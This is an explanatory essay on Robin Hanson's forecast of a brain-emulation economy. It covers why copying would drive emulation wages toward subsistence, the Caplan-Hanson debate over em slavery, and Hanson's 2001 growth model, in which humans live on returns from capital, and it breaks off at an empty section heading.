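# Biological humans as investors in an economy of brain emulations

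## The scenario: emulations work and humans live on their assets

A brain emulation, or "em", is software that reproduces the signalling of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. Science fiction writers and futurists have long discussed the idea, often calling the result an "upload" and arguing over whether it would be conscious or still be the same person. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, set those questions aside and asked what cheap emulations would do to wages, growth and wealth. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) forecasts an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work and biological humans cannot earn a wage, but live well because they own much of the capital from which the economy grows. These "human owners" live on the returns from their assets, as many retirees do today.

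### What an emulation is

Hanson describes how to make an emulation in the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters. Engineers scan a person's brain in enough detail to record what its cells are like and how they connect, then build a computer model that passes signals around in the same way. The model is good enough when it responds to the same inputs with nearly the same outputs as the original person. People could talk to it and offer it a job. This requires fast, cheap computers, sufficiently detailed scanners, and accurate models of how each kind of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

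Engineers would not need to understand how the brain thinks to make an emulation. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay on the subject, Hanson (1994) compared the process to "porting" software. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without knowing how it works. Similarly, engineers who could model single brain cells could move a whole mind onto a computer without understanding its larger organisation.

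Because an em is software, its owner or the em itself can copy it exactly. The copy starts with the original's memories, skills and personality, and the two diverge only as their experiences differ. One trained lawyer can become a thousand without anyone raising or schooling the rest. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one scanned person a "clan", and he expects the thousand or so most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Copying also makes backups possible, and Hanson thinks ems could afford to save one at least every five minutes of subjective time.

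Ems can also run at different speeds. Hanson assumes that the hardware cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An em at 1,000 times human speed experiences 1,000 years of subjective time in one calendar year. Its hardware costs 1,000 times as much per calendar hour as that of an em at human speed, but the same per subjective hour.

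Hanson assumes that engineers cannot redesign an em. They can apply a limited set of "tweaks", which the blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), likens to the effects of psychiatric drugs, but they understand too little to reorganise the mind or build a better one. If ems stay close to human, then economics and sociology should describe them too. And if minds are too complicated to redesign, they are probably also too complicated to write from scratch, so no cheaper kind of AI takes the ems' jobs. Hanson supposes that ordinary AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which looks much less likely in 2026 than it did in 2016. Even at the time, the reviewer at Bayesian Investor, in *The Age of Em* (2016), considered the assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand among the most uncertain in the book.

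Hanson expects an em's mind to age and, after a few subjective centuries, become too inflexible to compete with younger copies, so the em has to retire. Because slower ems cost less to run, it can retire very cheaply by running very slowly. The em world would thus have its own population of slow, idle savers whose survival depends on stable institutions, and Hanson repeatedly compares biological humans to them.

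### How the forecast developed

Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* already contained most of the economic argument. Uploads who found life worth living at low pay would keep copying themselves until wages fell to what they would accept. Total wealth would still rise, and Hanson told readers who did not upload that they could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". For this to happen, most people would have to hold about the same fraction of their wealth in each form of capital, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and a large enough part of upload wages would have to go to repaying those loans. He advised readers to move into mutual funds and real estate, and to look for ways to sell fractions of their future wages. He said those who did not want to be copied in large numbers should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", as their descendants' share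 of total wealth and population declined.

Hanson then put part of this scenario into equations. In September 1998 he announced a first draft, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, as covering "uploads or AIs". The later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 2001), treats uploading as just one route to machines that can replace human workers. With parameter values he considered conservative, the arrival of such machines shortens the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 18 months, and wages fall along with the price of computers. Hanson was more guarded about human incomes than in the essay. They can rise rapidly if humans keep a constant fraction of all capital, but the model assumes this fraction without explaining how humans would maintain it.

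*What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), a short chapter, already gives the later picture of human life, in which humans control most of the Earth outside the em cities and live on their investments in the em economy. The book followed in 2016, and a revised paperback with 18% more text came out in 2018. Hanson lists the new sections in the paperback's preface, which he posted on Overcoming Bias as *Age of Em Paperback*. They cover topics such as slavery and what comes after ems, and judging by their titles, none is about human owners.

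In 1994 Hanson called the scenario "rather likely" as scenarios go, and in the book he guesses that the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale will be emulations. He is less confident that his analysis will prove useful. In the first edition he expected it to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% without that condition. In the 2018 preface he gave it at least a 5% chance of usefully informing the real future.

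### The main numbers

In the book, the typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, and the economy doubles roughly every month. The em era, the period when emulations do nearly all work and no cheaper kind of mind has replaced them, lasts a year or two of calendar time.

Hanson bases the monthly doubling on two rougher clues, not on the growth model of 2001. The first is that machine shops and factories today take about one to three months to make machines worth as much as the ones they contain. If factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, the whole economy might grow at roughly that pace. The second is that growth has sped up sharply twice before. Hanson estimates that the forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000 and the industrial economy every 15. Farming economies thus grew about 250 times faster than forager ones, and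 industrial economies about 67 times faster than farming ones. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson describes such projections as resting on "poorly understood empirical regularities taken from only a few data points", and he chose one month as a round figure.

The estimate of the era's length comes from the same trend. In each past era, the economy doubled only seven to ten times before a faster-growing era began. At one doubling a month, ten doublings take less than a year and multiply output about a thousandfold.

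To the ems none of this feels quick. A month is more than 80 subjective years at the typical speed, so an em would see its economy double about once in a long human lifetime. The whole era would last one or two thousand subjective years for such an em. (Hanson writes of "several millennia", which needs either faster ems or a longer era.)

### What happens to the humans

Ems crowd into a few tall, hot cities full of computer hardware and cooling pipes. These cities are probably toxic to people, and humans live elsewhere. In Klein's (2016) interview, *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that ems would leave the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while".

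In an abstract of the book's chapter on humans, which appears on the index site ScienceGate, Hanson predicts that the human world will mostly look as it did before. A typical em lives through almost three years while a human lives through one day, and a year or two of human time is too short for people to change their habits and institutions very much. The changes that do occur come from outside, through wars, a flood of new products, and shifts in wages, interest rates and land rents. Human wages fall to nothing, but humans "originally owned everything from which the em economy arose", so as a group they could stay wealthy and might hope to be what Hanson calls "the retirees of this new world".

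Humans would be retirees in a fast-growing economy. Hanson expects the human wealth share, the fraction of all wealth that humans own, to fall while the amount they own grows. If wealth grew a thousandfold along with output, humans whose share had halved would still be 500 times richer. Their influence would shrink with their share. Hanson writes that ems would feel gratitude toward humans but not respect.

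All this takes up very little of the book. "Humans" is one of roughly 150 sections in the draft table of contents that Hanson posted before publication. Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, estimated in a post for Econlib (2016) that about 2% of the text concerns biological humans, or about eight of the first edition's 426 pages. Caplan took this as a sign that Hanson had quietly decided that ems are the people who matter. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that very little happens to humans during the em era, so giving humans and ems equal space would have made the book very short.

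That is a fair answer from someone writing about ems, but it is less help to a human who wants to know whether their money is safe. Hanson also warns in the chapter abstract that social prediction works better for the middle of a society than for its edges, and humans in this scenario are at the edge. His forecast covers only the em era, which lasts a year or two, while most humans alive at its start would still have decades to live. He told Caplan that he could say little about what comes afterwards, and that a "reasonable hope" was not the same as telling people not to worry.

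### Four claims

Humans' comfortable retirement depends on four claims: em wages fall to near subsistence, total wealth soars, humans start out owning the capital, and their ownership is respected. Any one of these could be false even if the other three were true. Because no em economy exists yet, the evidence for all four is indirect, and each claim rests on a different kind of evidence.

The claim about wages rests mostly on economic reasoning. An em's subsistence wage just covers its hardware, energy, cooling and upkeep. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once some 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks are available. Wages would fall this far because ems could be copied freely, so a worldwide limit on copying could prevent it, though Hanson thinks such a limit would require surveillance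 that is hard to manage. Although each em would earn little, he expects wages to take a larger share of world income than they do now, because there would be so many workers. That makes it less clear how much would be left for investors.

Caplan is most scornful about growth. In his 2016 Econlib review of the book, he wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate, since zoning, regulation, scarce natural resources and mishaps would get in the way. Hanson replied that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that cleared the obstacles might quickly dominate the rest. Formal growth models and facts about how fast factories can reproduce themselves bear on this dispute. The answer matters greatly to humans because, if the economy grew at 5% a year, ems who worked for almost nothing would still take their jobs, but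 the returns that were supposed to make up for the lost wages would be far smaller.

Humanity as a whole would, almost by definition, own the capital at the start, because before ems exist there is nobody else to own it. But each person would have to live on their own assets. Hanson told Klein that humans would be rich "collectively", but a person with no savings would have no share of that wealth. In the 1994 essay he observed that most wealth consists of people's ability to work, which ems would make worthless. Data on who owns what today, together with some portfolio arithmetic, can show how many people would have enough, and how fast the human share would shrink as ems saved and invested for themselves.

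Hanson compares humans in this scenario to retirees today. Workers don't rob retirees, partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial system that the workers also rely on, and partly because they have personal ties to old people. Ems who shared banks, courts and friendships with humans might leave human property alone for the same reasons. Caplan agrees that humans would hold most of the wealth, but thinks this could get them killed if ems are as human as Hanson supposes, because many em generations would pass in one human year and a small risk of conflict in each would add up quickly. The evidence on this question has to come from the history of people who owned much and produced little, and from strategic and political arguments about what ems would gain and lose by taking the property, since equations and portfolio data can't settle it.

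## Why copying would push emulations' wages towards subsistence

In his 1994 essay, Hanson began his forecast of em wages with an imaginary contract lawyer who is already an em. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. To keep the case simple, Hanson assumed that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. She might well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends largely on money. If the copy's wage as a lawyer, plus interest on any savings it starts with, covers some minimum standard of living, she has no reason to refuse.

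The copy doesn't need savings. If lawyers earn well above the original lawyer's minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its computer, repay the loan, and still be glad to exist. The lender could be an investor or the original lawyer herself, and Hanson noted that the deal might look more like a joint investment than a loan. The lowest expected income at which the original will agree to one more copy also depends a little on her own tastes, since she may enjoy the company of copies and dislike their competition.

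Each copy adds a lawyer to the market and pushes lawyers' pay down, and she keeps agreeing to be copied until pay reaches her threshold. Hanson conceded that many ems, "perhaps even most", might not reason this way. Their refusals hardly matter, because a lender who hears "no" from one lawyer can make another thousand copies of a lawyer who said "yes". Today an employer who needs a thousand more lawyers has to pay enough to attract a thousand more people, including some who would rather do something else. With copying, pay falls to near the lowest wage that any one competent and willing lawyer will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their work even though there are more lawyers than before, and a large fraction of the new ones are copies of one woman. Hanson added in a footnote that this requires enough willing ems that they can't conspire to keep wages high.

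Low wages would also spread to trades in which no em is trained. If a trade pays enough above an em's minimum to cover the cost of learning it, a lender can fund a copy to learn it. Hanson expected several obstacles to slow this down. Early ems would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. New workers learn mostly from colleagues, who at first would be humans working at human speed. A large family of copies might also think too much alike to do well in creative work, which could protect some wages for longer.

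### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contract law, however many lawyers share it, and 1,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 each. An em at human speed needs $600 a year for energy, cooling and upkeep, and $400 a year to repay the loan on its computer, so its subsistence wage is $1,000 a year. Lawyer A agrees to be copied only if each copy will earn at least $300 a year above subsistence. Lawyer B is just as good and would accept $100.

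| Stage (invented figures) | Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Upkeep and loan payment | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ems | 1,000 humans | $100,000 | none | $100,000 |
| Early copying | 10,000, mostly copies of A | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| A refuses further copies | about 77,000 copies of A | $1,300 | $1,000 | $300 |
| B enters the market | about 91,000 copies of B | $1,100 | $1,000 | $100 |

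A was willing to work for almost 99% less than a human lawyer but still lost the market to B. Neither the average lawyer's preferences nor the assumption about clients' spending affected the final wage. The spending assumption determines only how many copies it takes to reach that wage. The loan payments on B's copies come to about $36 million a year, and such lending is one way humans might share in the proceeds.

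The example leaves out training. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson described the wage for a job as the sum of the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training one em divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete. If B's legal education cost $1 million, each of her 91,000 copies would need to recover only about $11. The extra payment for a second competitor matters because a lawyer with no rival could hold out for far more than her minimum.

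### Which minds multiply

B's copies displaced A's because B wanted less. If the same thing happened in every trade, it would change what the typical person is like. Hanson expected falling wages to select for capable people who value life even when it is hard, until the preferences of the few most extreme early ems became the norm. Lenders would speed this up by looking for able people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay.

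Something similar could happen to biological humans, but much more slowly. Hanson mentioned the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. A minority like that could eventually outnumber everyone else, but a few centuries is only about a dozen generations, and children don't reliably keep their parents' values. An em's copy starts out with exactly the same values as the original, and it can run as soon as a factory has built a computer for it.

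Hanson expected the lasting lineages to be those that put their money wherever it earned the best long-term return, whether in another copy, a new skill or useful leisure. Selection would therefore not favour poverty for its own sake. Ems reluctant to copy themselves would make up a shrinking share of the population, but so, eventually, would ems who made copies just because they liked having them, since those copies wouldn't pay for themselves. The lasting lineages would also be relaxed about a copy ending. Suppose a copy has a small chance of making a fortune and a large chance of going broke and losing its computer. Many people would refuse to create it, but those who regarded its likely end as no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk would leave more copies.

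Wages could stop falling at either of two floors. They reach a *values limit* when almost no capable em thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. They reach a *subsistence limit* when any further cut in an em's living standard would reduce its output so much that it couldn't afford even the lower standard. In the example, $1,300 and $1,100 are values limits and $1,000 is the subsistence limit. Hanson accepted that with today's values, wages would reach the values limit first, since few people who would make productive ems would work for bare subsistence. But he expected selection to keep lowering that limit. He thought ordinary human variety would be enough for this, though he feared that somebody would try drugs or torture if they worked.

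Scott Alexander expected employers to go further. In his review on Slate Star Codex, he imagined them giving ems a simulated stimulant aimed at particular parts of the brain. It would have no body to harm, and employers could reload a backup if the mind broke. A contract lawyer who began to daydream about philosophy would get a bigger dose. If employers also controlled their workers' reward centres, the workers might want nothing except to do their tasks, and their values would no longer set a limit. Hanson replied in *Age of Em Criticism* that his book cites research on the breaks and vacations that make people most productive. That research is about people with unedited brains, so it doesn't answer Alexander's worry about edited ones.

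### How near to subsistence?

The book's factor-of-four estimate assumes 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful tweaks. In a comment under *Age of Em Criticism* that is evidently his own, Hanson reasoned that most product markets have a limited number of suppliers and em labour markets would too, so what matters is how many kinds of worker the economy needs. A thousand humans, each trained and tweaked in a thousand ways, make a million varieties, which he thought "should be plenty". That is a judgement about the variety of jobs, which nobody has measured.

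Estimates of the number of originals also vary. Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, reported that Hanson expected a few hundred people, perhaps a thousand. A reader of Hanson's post had heard him say about 100 in a podcast and wondered whether relying on so few people was safe. With fewer originals, it is more likely that some trade will have only one really good lawyer or engineer to copy, which would weaken competition in that trade.

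A factor of four would allow any wage up to $4,000 in the worked example. Peter McCluskey, the investor who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, asked whether "somewhat close to subsistence" meant 1% above it or 50%, and he thought the book suggested the larger figure. Evidently it was Hanson who replied under the review, admitting that the book should have been clearer and guessing that 10% would be typical, with variation between individuals. The difference matters to human owners as well as to ems, because B's copies could save almost nothing at $1,010 a year, while at $1,500 a frugal copy could invest a third of its pay and start buying assets from humans.

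A commenter on Overcoming Bias remembered another figure from the book, a wage of about twice the hardware cost. This may not conflict with the 10% guess. According to Hanson's chapter summaries, an em spends about as much on energy and cooling as on hardware rent, so twice the hardware cost could be bare subsistence.

An em at subsistence could live more comfortably than a medieval peasant did. It need never be hungry, cold or ill, and good virtual surroundings cost little compared with running a brain. McCluskey thought one could reasonably describe such ems as rich people with high living expenses. They would have little free time.

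### Equal wages, big clans and short lives

Copying would also make wages much more equal. Today employers pay extra for clever or healthy workers because such workers are scarce. In a passage of the book that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson argues that this premium mostly disappears when the most skilled em can be as plentiful as any other. Jobs that take longer to learn would still pay somewhat more. Employers who now hire few lawyers because they are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Wealth could still be very unequal, however. Hanson's chapter summaries predict large differences in speed and lifespan, and an em who lives indefinitely has longer to accumulate wealth.

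Even in the fiercest competition, the best clan in a trade could keep a small premium, because it can charge for its lead over the second best. Hanson estimates this premium in *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the 2018 paperback posted on Overcoming Bias. He imagines drawing ten billion people at random from a normal distribution of ability. On average, the best would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the second best only about 0.147 standard deviations behind the best. Using the spread of wages today to convert ability into output, he finds the best worker four to five times as productive as the median person but only a little over 3% more productive than the second best. If ems are most productive at 70 hours a week, this lead would let the winner take about 20 minutes of extra leisure a day.

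Hanson considers that an underestimate, because extreme talent is probably more spread out than a normal distribution implies and because top clans might coordinate. If the best two agreed on wages and competed only with the third, they could take 30 and 10 extra minutes. He estimates two to six extra minutes per working hour, on top of the roughly six minutes of break an em needs to do its best work. Since almost every em would belong to a clan that is the best at something, he takes this to be the typical em's leisure. Readers pointed out that a clan might not spend the money on leisure, and Hanson agreed that he had calculated only how much leisure it could afford.

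Much of the work would go to copies that last less than a day, which Hanson calls "spurs". An em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs 24 hours of computer time for eight hours of labour. A spur that starts fresh, works eight hours and then ends needs only eight, so each hour of its work costs a third as much, as Hanson told io9. His chapter summaries put the saving at a factor of two or three, which is consistent with ems otherwise working 8 to 12 hours a day. Most ems would be spurs, and many of their tasks would take about a subjective hour. An employer might also let some spurs retire at very slow speed instead of ending them.

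The drawback is that what a spur has learned is lost when it ends. When a reader asked on Econlib why anyone would leave an em running after it had finished a task, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. Even these longer careers might end abruptly. In a 2008 forecast that he quoted again in *Ems Like Alters?* on Overcoming Bias, he pictured millions of cheap copies of each expensively trained em, all evicted from their hardware once their training became obsolete.

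### Who would want so many ems?

Bill Woolsey, commenting on Econlib, couldn't see why anyone would make so many ems. He argued that people used to have large families because they wanted sex, a connection birth control has since broken, and that copying an em isn't a side effect of something people already want to do. Companies buy the computers they need for some purpose and then install the software; they don't build more computers just because the software is free. To Woolsey, an economy that put nearly all its resources into housing more ems looked like a massive market failure.

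Hanson had already replied to an earlier version of this on Econlib. He wrote that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling and the like. This describes what the ems would make, but not why anyone would pay for it. Another commenter, Mark Bahner, suggested that the purpose could be to have a million or a billion times as many people working on solar power, fusion and cancer. That may explain a large em population, though perhaps not one that grows until wages fall to subsistence.

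The contract lawyer's story offers a better answer. Nobody in it wants a large population. A client wants a contract, a lender wants a return, and a copy would rather exist than not. They keep making deals as long as an extra em earns more than it costs, and together those deals produce the large population. Woolsey asked why humans would allow this if they were in charge. A human owner would help bring it about just by choosing the most profitable investment.

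Hanson reports a different doubt from the economist Peter St Onge, who couldn't believe that the value of an extra worker would ever fall as low as the small cost of running an em, however many ems there were. But as long as an extra em earns more than its computer costs, somebody can profit by building another computer. If factories can't keep up, ems will bid against each other for the existing computers, and the rent will rise towards the wage. An em's subsistence cost is a market price, so the gap can close because wages fall or because rents rise. In St Onge's case, ems would still have little left after paying rent, but the computers' owners would do very well.

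### Holding back the copies

A clan is the obvious candidate to restrict supply, since its members have reason to trust each other. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families of copies would decide centrally how many to make, to control their price. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that this would fail because a copy facing deletion will take any wage that pays for its computer. If just one defector agrees to further copies of itself, they form a new clan that takes over the work at cost. A contract against defecting would need someone to enforce it, since a copy about to be deleted has nothing to lose by breaking it.

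Hanson replied that the clan pays for training and marketing and takes a share of wages in return. A copy that owes its clan this share can't accept a job at exactly subsistence, and clans that fail to collect go bankrupt. The exchange left open how clans would enforce payment. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that such discipline might arise if selection favoured groups of related ems who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. But if even a perfectly disciplined clan charges more than its lead over the next clan is worth, employers will hire the next clan instead. Hanson estimates that lead at a few per cent. Many clans would therefore have to act together to hold wages far above subsistence.

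Governments could try to keep wages above subsistence. Hanson expected strong political pressure to ban ems or their copying, but thought that without a world government or firm treaties, a ban would only delay them until some country allowed them. He preferred to tax ems and give the proceeds to people who lost out, though he noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. Minimum wages would have similar problems. He told io9 that places with high minimums would lose business to places without them, and that the higher the minimum, the more people would run hidden copies of themselves to get round it, which perhaps only draconian enforcement could stop.

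Participants in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discussed a gentler rule under which the law would treat all the copies of one person as a single citizen, with one vote and perhaps one basic income. The group would have to support every copy it made. Others replied that a market economy already requires people to pay for their own copies, and that groups that chose to be large and poor would soon contain most of the population. Protecting the less competitive groups would require a single power able to enforce the law everywhere.

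The education reformer Neerav Kingsland wondered whether copying oneself might become taboo, as teenage pregnancy is today. A taboo would have to bind every capable em, because a single lawyer who ignored it could make enough copies to take every legal job. Limits on copying would likewise have to cover every country if those that allow it grow much faster than the rest. Hanson has not shown that governments would fail to limit copying. He told io9 that he assumes light regulation partly because it is easier to analyse. If the major powers agreed on limits before ems became cheap, and could detect hidden computers, wages might stay well above subsistence.

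### Paying ems or owning them

Caplan doubts that Hanson's lawyer would get the chance to negotiate. Caplan (2016) argued that most people wouldn't see ems as human and the law would follow public opinion, so the humans who made the first ems could choose docile minds and treat them as they liked. In his view, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner doesn't know what the worker can do. In an Econlib exchange with Hanson, he gave the example of an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output and then has to kill 90% of the workforce. With ems, the owner could test a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved, and demand the same of all the others. In another post that month, Caplan (2016) added that docile slaves are also more profitable, because the owner saves the cost of frightening them.

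Hanson answered this with a story about a galley in *Oarsman Pay Parable* on Overcoming Bias. A boss who can watch every rower can whip the ones who slack. If the boss sees only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew. If he sees only the day of arrival, the crew may be punished for bad weather. Punishment motivates people less as the link between effort and outcome gets noisier, and in complicated jobs that link is very noisy. Testing copies would show an owner how able a clan is, but not what a particular em has noticed about a customer this morning or whether an angry em is quietly sabotaging the work. Hanson concluded that complex jobs call for decent treatment and broad rewards.

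Caplan's best counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked in fear of execution and built the bomb quickly. He argued on Econlib that research on motivating workers is mostly about people who can quit, and that threats work differently on people who can't. His point about the research is fair, but one weapons programme is weak evidence about a whole economy. Hanson noted that forced labourers under Stalin and Hitler weren't generally known for their productivity, and Caplan replied that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

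In a comment on Caplan's post, McCluskey argued that human owners would have trouble supervising ems. If an owner checked on the workers once a day, an ordinary em would go three or four subjective years between inspections, about as long as the longest sea voyages lasted a few centuries ago. The fastest em managers would go millennia. Owners would have to rely on em overseers, and would have the same trouble supervising them.

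In *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reviews the economics of slavery and sorts the arrangements by how much the owner controls. Under full control, the owner directs the slave's actions and uses pain freely, as in mines and on plantations. Slaves in skilled or household work often had more discretion and kept some of what they earned. A debtor is mostly free but must make payments, and a ransomed slave buys back the remaining rights, often on credit. Hanson thinks debt would be good enough for most em jobs, since it gives the investor a return without reducing the worker's motivation. He also wrote that slaves were usually a minority where slavery was common, about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, thought the review was too quick and some of its statements were wrong. The figure for the South is too low,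 since about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved in the 1860 census.

Hanson told io9 that slavery pays little when free workers earn close to subsistence anyway. An owner who enslaved one of B's copies would save only $100 a year in wages and would have to pay for guards out of that. This doesn't refute Caplan's argument, because the owner he describes also hopes to get more work out of the em, and a 20% rise in output could be worth more than the whole saving on wages. Most people would refuse to be slaves, but that wouldn't help much, because Hanson acknowledges that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job for which slavery was cheaper.

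The first ems would have some protection. Early scans would destroy the brain, so the volunteers would be successful people giving up their bodies. Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that they would do so only if they expected decent treatment. He offers little assurance that attitudes would stay the same afterwards. I find no reason in Hanson's or Caplan's argument to think em labour would be expensive.

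Whether employers paid ems or owned them, an hour of em work would cost little more than the hardware needed to run the em. Unlike paid ems, though, enslaved ems couldn't save. Caplan, who doubts that ems would be conscious, expects em slavery to leave humans "fabulously rich and safe".

### The Malthusian record

Hanson calls near-subsistence em wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. In a passage that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson points out that almost all humans lived on such wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. Caplan wrote there that the Malthusian model has failed colossally for biological humans for centuries, but he accepted that it "finally comes into its own" once minds can be copied like software.

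The long poverty before industry supports part of the argument, because it makes it plausible that wages can stay low for thousands of years although nobody wants them to. The Black Death fits too, since European wages rose after the plague killed much of the workforce and fell again as the population recovered. Hanson used the same history to argue against Kingsland and St Onge, noting that taboos against having children didn't usually keep the value of an extra worker's labour high.

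The comparison with farmers is weaker on why populations grow. Farmers had children for reasons that had little to do with the labour market, and when birth control let them choose, many chose small families even as they grew richer. Ems would multiply because lenders and employers found it profitable. This makes the pressure on wages stronger in one way, because copies of a few willing ems can replace any number of reluctant ones much faster than parents can raise children. It also makes the pressure easier to control, at least in principle, because a government can regulate lenders and computer factories more easily than it can regulate how many children people have.

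An em's subsistence wage falls whenever computers get cheaper, so its pay could keep dropping while it lived exactly as before. A farm labourer's subsistence was mostly food, and it couldn't fall far before people starved. An em who couldn't earn even a subsistence wage could also run more slowly and stay free on a smaller income, which no peasant could do.

In Woolsey's account of Malthus's world, wages stay at subsistence while landowners, who don't need to work, enjoy "lives of plenty in a crowded world". Hanson hopes humans would hold roughly the landowners' position. Woolsey added that the land might instead be split among so many owners that each earned only a little. Bostrom considers a similar outcome for humans, most of whom might scrape by on their savings amid technology they couldn't afford. *Superintelligence 18*, a guide to his chapter, calls this unlikely as long as humans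 have some capital, don't lose too much of it to theft or clever manoeuvring, and don't multiply too fast.

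## What growth models say about human wages and returns to owners

Malthus's landowners lived well because farm workers needed their land and nobody could make more of it. Factories can make more computers, and more cheaply every year, so computer owners can't count on the same advantage. In his 2001 paper, Hanson used a small growth model to work out what would happen to workers and owners in such an economy. How human retirees fare in the model depends on a condition that Hanson assumed rather than derived, so the model can't establish that this condition will hold.

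### Why wages follow the price of computers

The model describes the whole economy with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is yearly output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, from factories and roads to people's education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so if labour grows by 1%, output grows by α%. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is αY/L.

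Hanson then writes labour as L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. An ordinary computer makes an accountant more productive, while a machine in U competes with the accountant for the job.

Investors build machine workers only if the machines earn enough to cover the cost of owning them. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of about 35% a year. A computer's owner forgoes interest at 5% of its price a year while its value falls at a rate of about 35%, so the computer must earn about 40% of its price a year. In Hanson's notation, it must earn (I − ln′P)P, where I is the interest rate, P is the price, and ln′P is the price's growth rate, which is negative here.

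If a computer that can replace a worker costs $1 million, it has to earn $400,000 a year, so nobody will use it to replace someone who earns $50,000. While computers cost too much to replace workers, the wage is αY/H, so it rises with output per person, as wages have in industrial countries. When the price reaches $125,000, the computer has to earn only $50,000, and investors start to build machine workers. They keep adjusting until a computer earns as much doing a worker's job as it does in any other use. This arbitrage condition ties human wages to computer prices. Two years later the computer costs $62,500, and if the interest rate hasn't changed, the wage is $25,000 for humans and machines alike.

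The copying argument gives the same result, since the contract lawyer's copies pushed her wage towards the cost of their hardware. In the equations, wages can fall below what a human needs to live on. Hanson noted that this could well happen if machines cost less than that to run.

### From 4.3% to 45% a year

In a formula of this type, the growth rate of output is the growth rate of technology plus each input's growth rate multiplied by that input's exponent. Most of the inputs depend on output. With a steady interest rate, other capital (K) grows as fast as output. The stock of ordinary computers (M) grows at the growth rate of output plus the rate at which computer prices fall. Before machine workers exist, labour grows only as fast as the human population.

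Write g for the growth of output, a for the growth of technology, n for population growth, and d for the rate at which computer prices fall. Putting the pieces together and solving for g gives:

g = (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machine workers are worth building, investors can add labour as they add computers, so labour also grows at g + d. The exponent α moves from the population term to the computer term:

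g = (a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson chose values he considered conservative. Labour has an exponent of 0.25, other capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. The population grows by 1.5% a year and technology by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years.

- Before machine workers: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48 = 4.3% a year, a doubling time of 16 years.
- After: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 45% a year, a doubling time of 18 months.

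The numerator grows fivefold because the supply of labour depends on the falling price of computers instead of on human families. The denominator shrinks by about half because more of the economy's output goes into making its own inputs, including workers. The 45% is an instantaneous rate, which compounds to about 57% over a full year. Output per worker falls because the number of machine workers grows even faster, at about 80% a year.

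The result is very sensitive to the exponents. Raising them by 20%, and lowering technology growth so that the economy still starts at its familiar rate, cuts the new doubling time to under six months. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. If its assumptions hold, the model gives good reason to expect a jump in growth, but little idea of the size. Hanson defended the 18-month doubling time partly by citing his projection from economic history, whose median date for a move to doubling times of one to two years was about 2025. That date has passed without such a change.

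The simple model also makes the switch too abrupt, because machines become able to do every job at once. In a second version, jobs are ranked by how large an advantage humans have over machines, and machines take over the jobs with the smallest human advantage first. Each automated job makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall. Wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, unless there are always further jobs with an ever larger human advantage. The switch could still take only four years, measured from when machines do a quarter of the jobs to when they do three-quarters, if output per person grows by 22% a year and the human advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one-quarter of the way up.

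### Jobs that only humans can do

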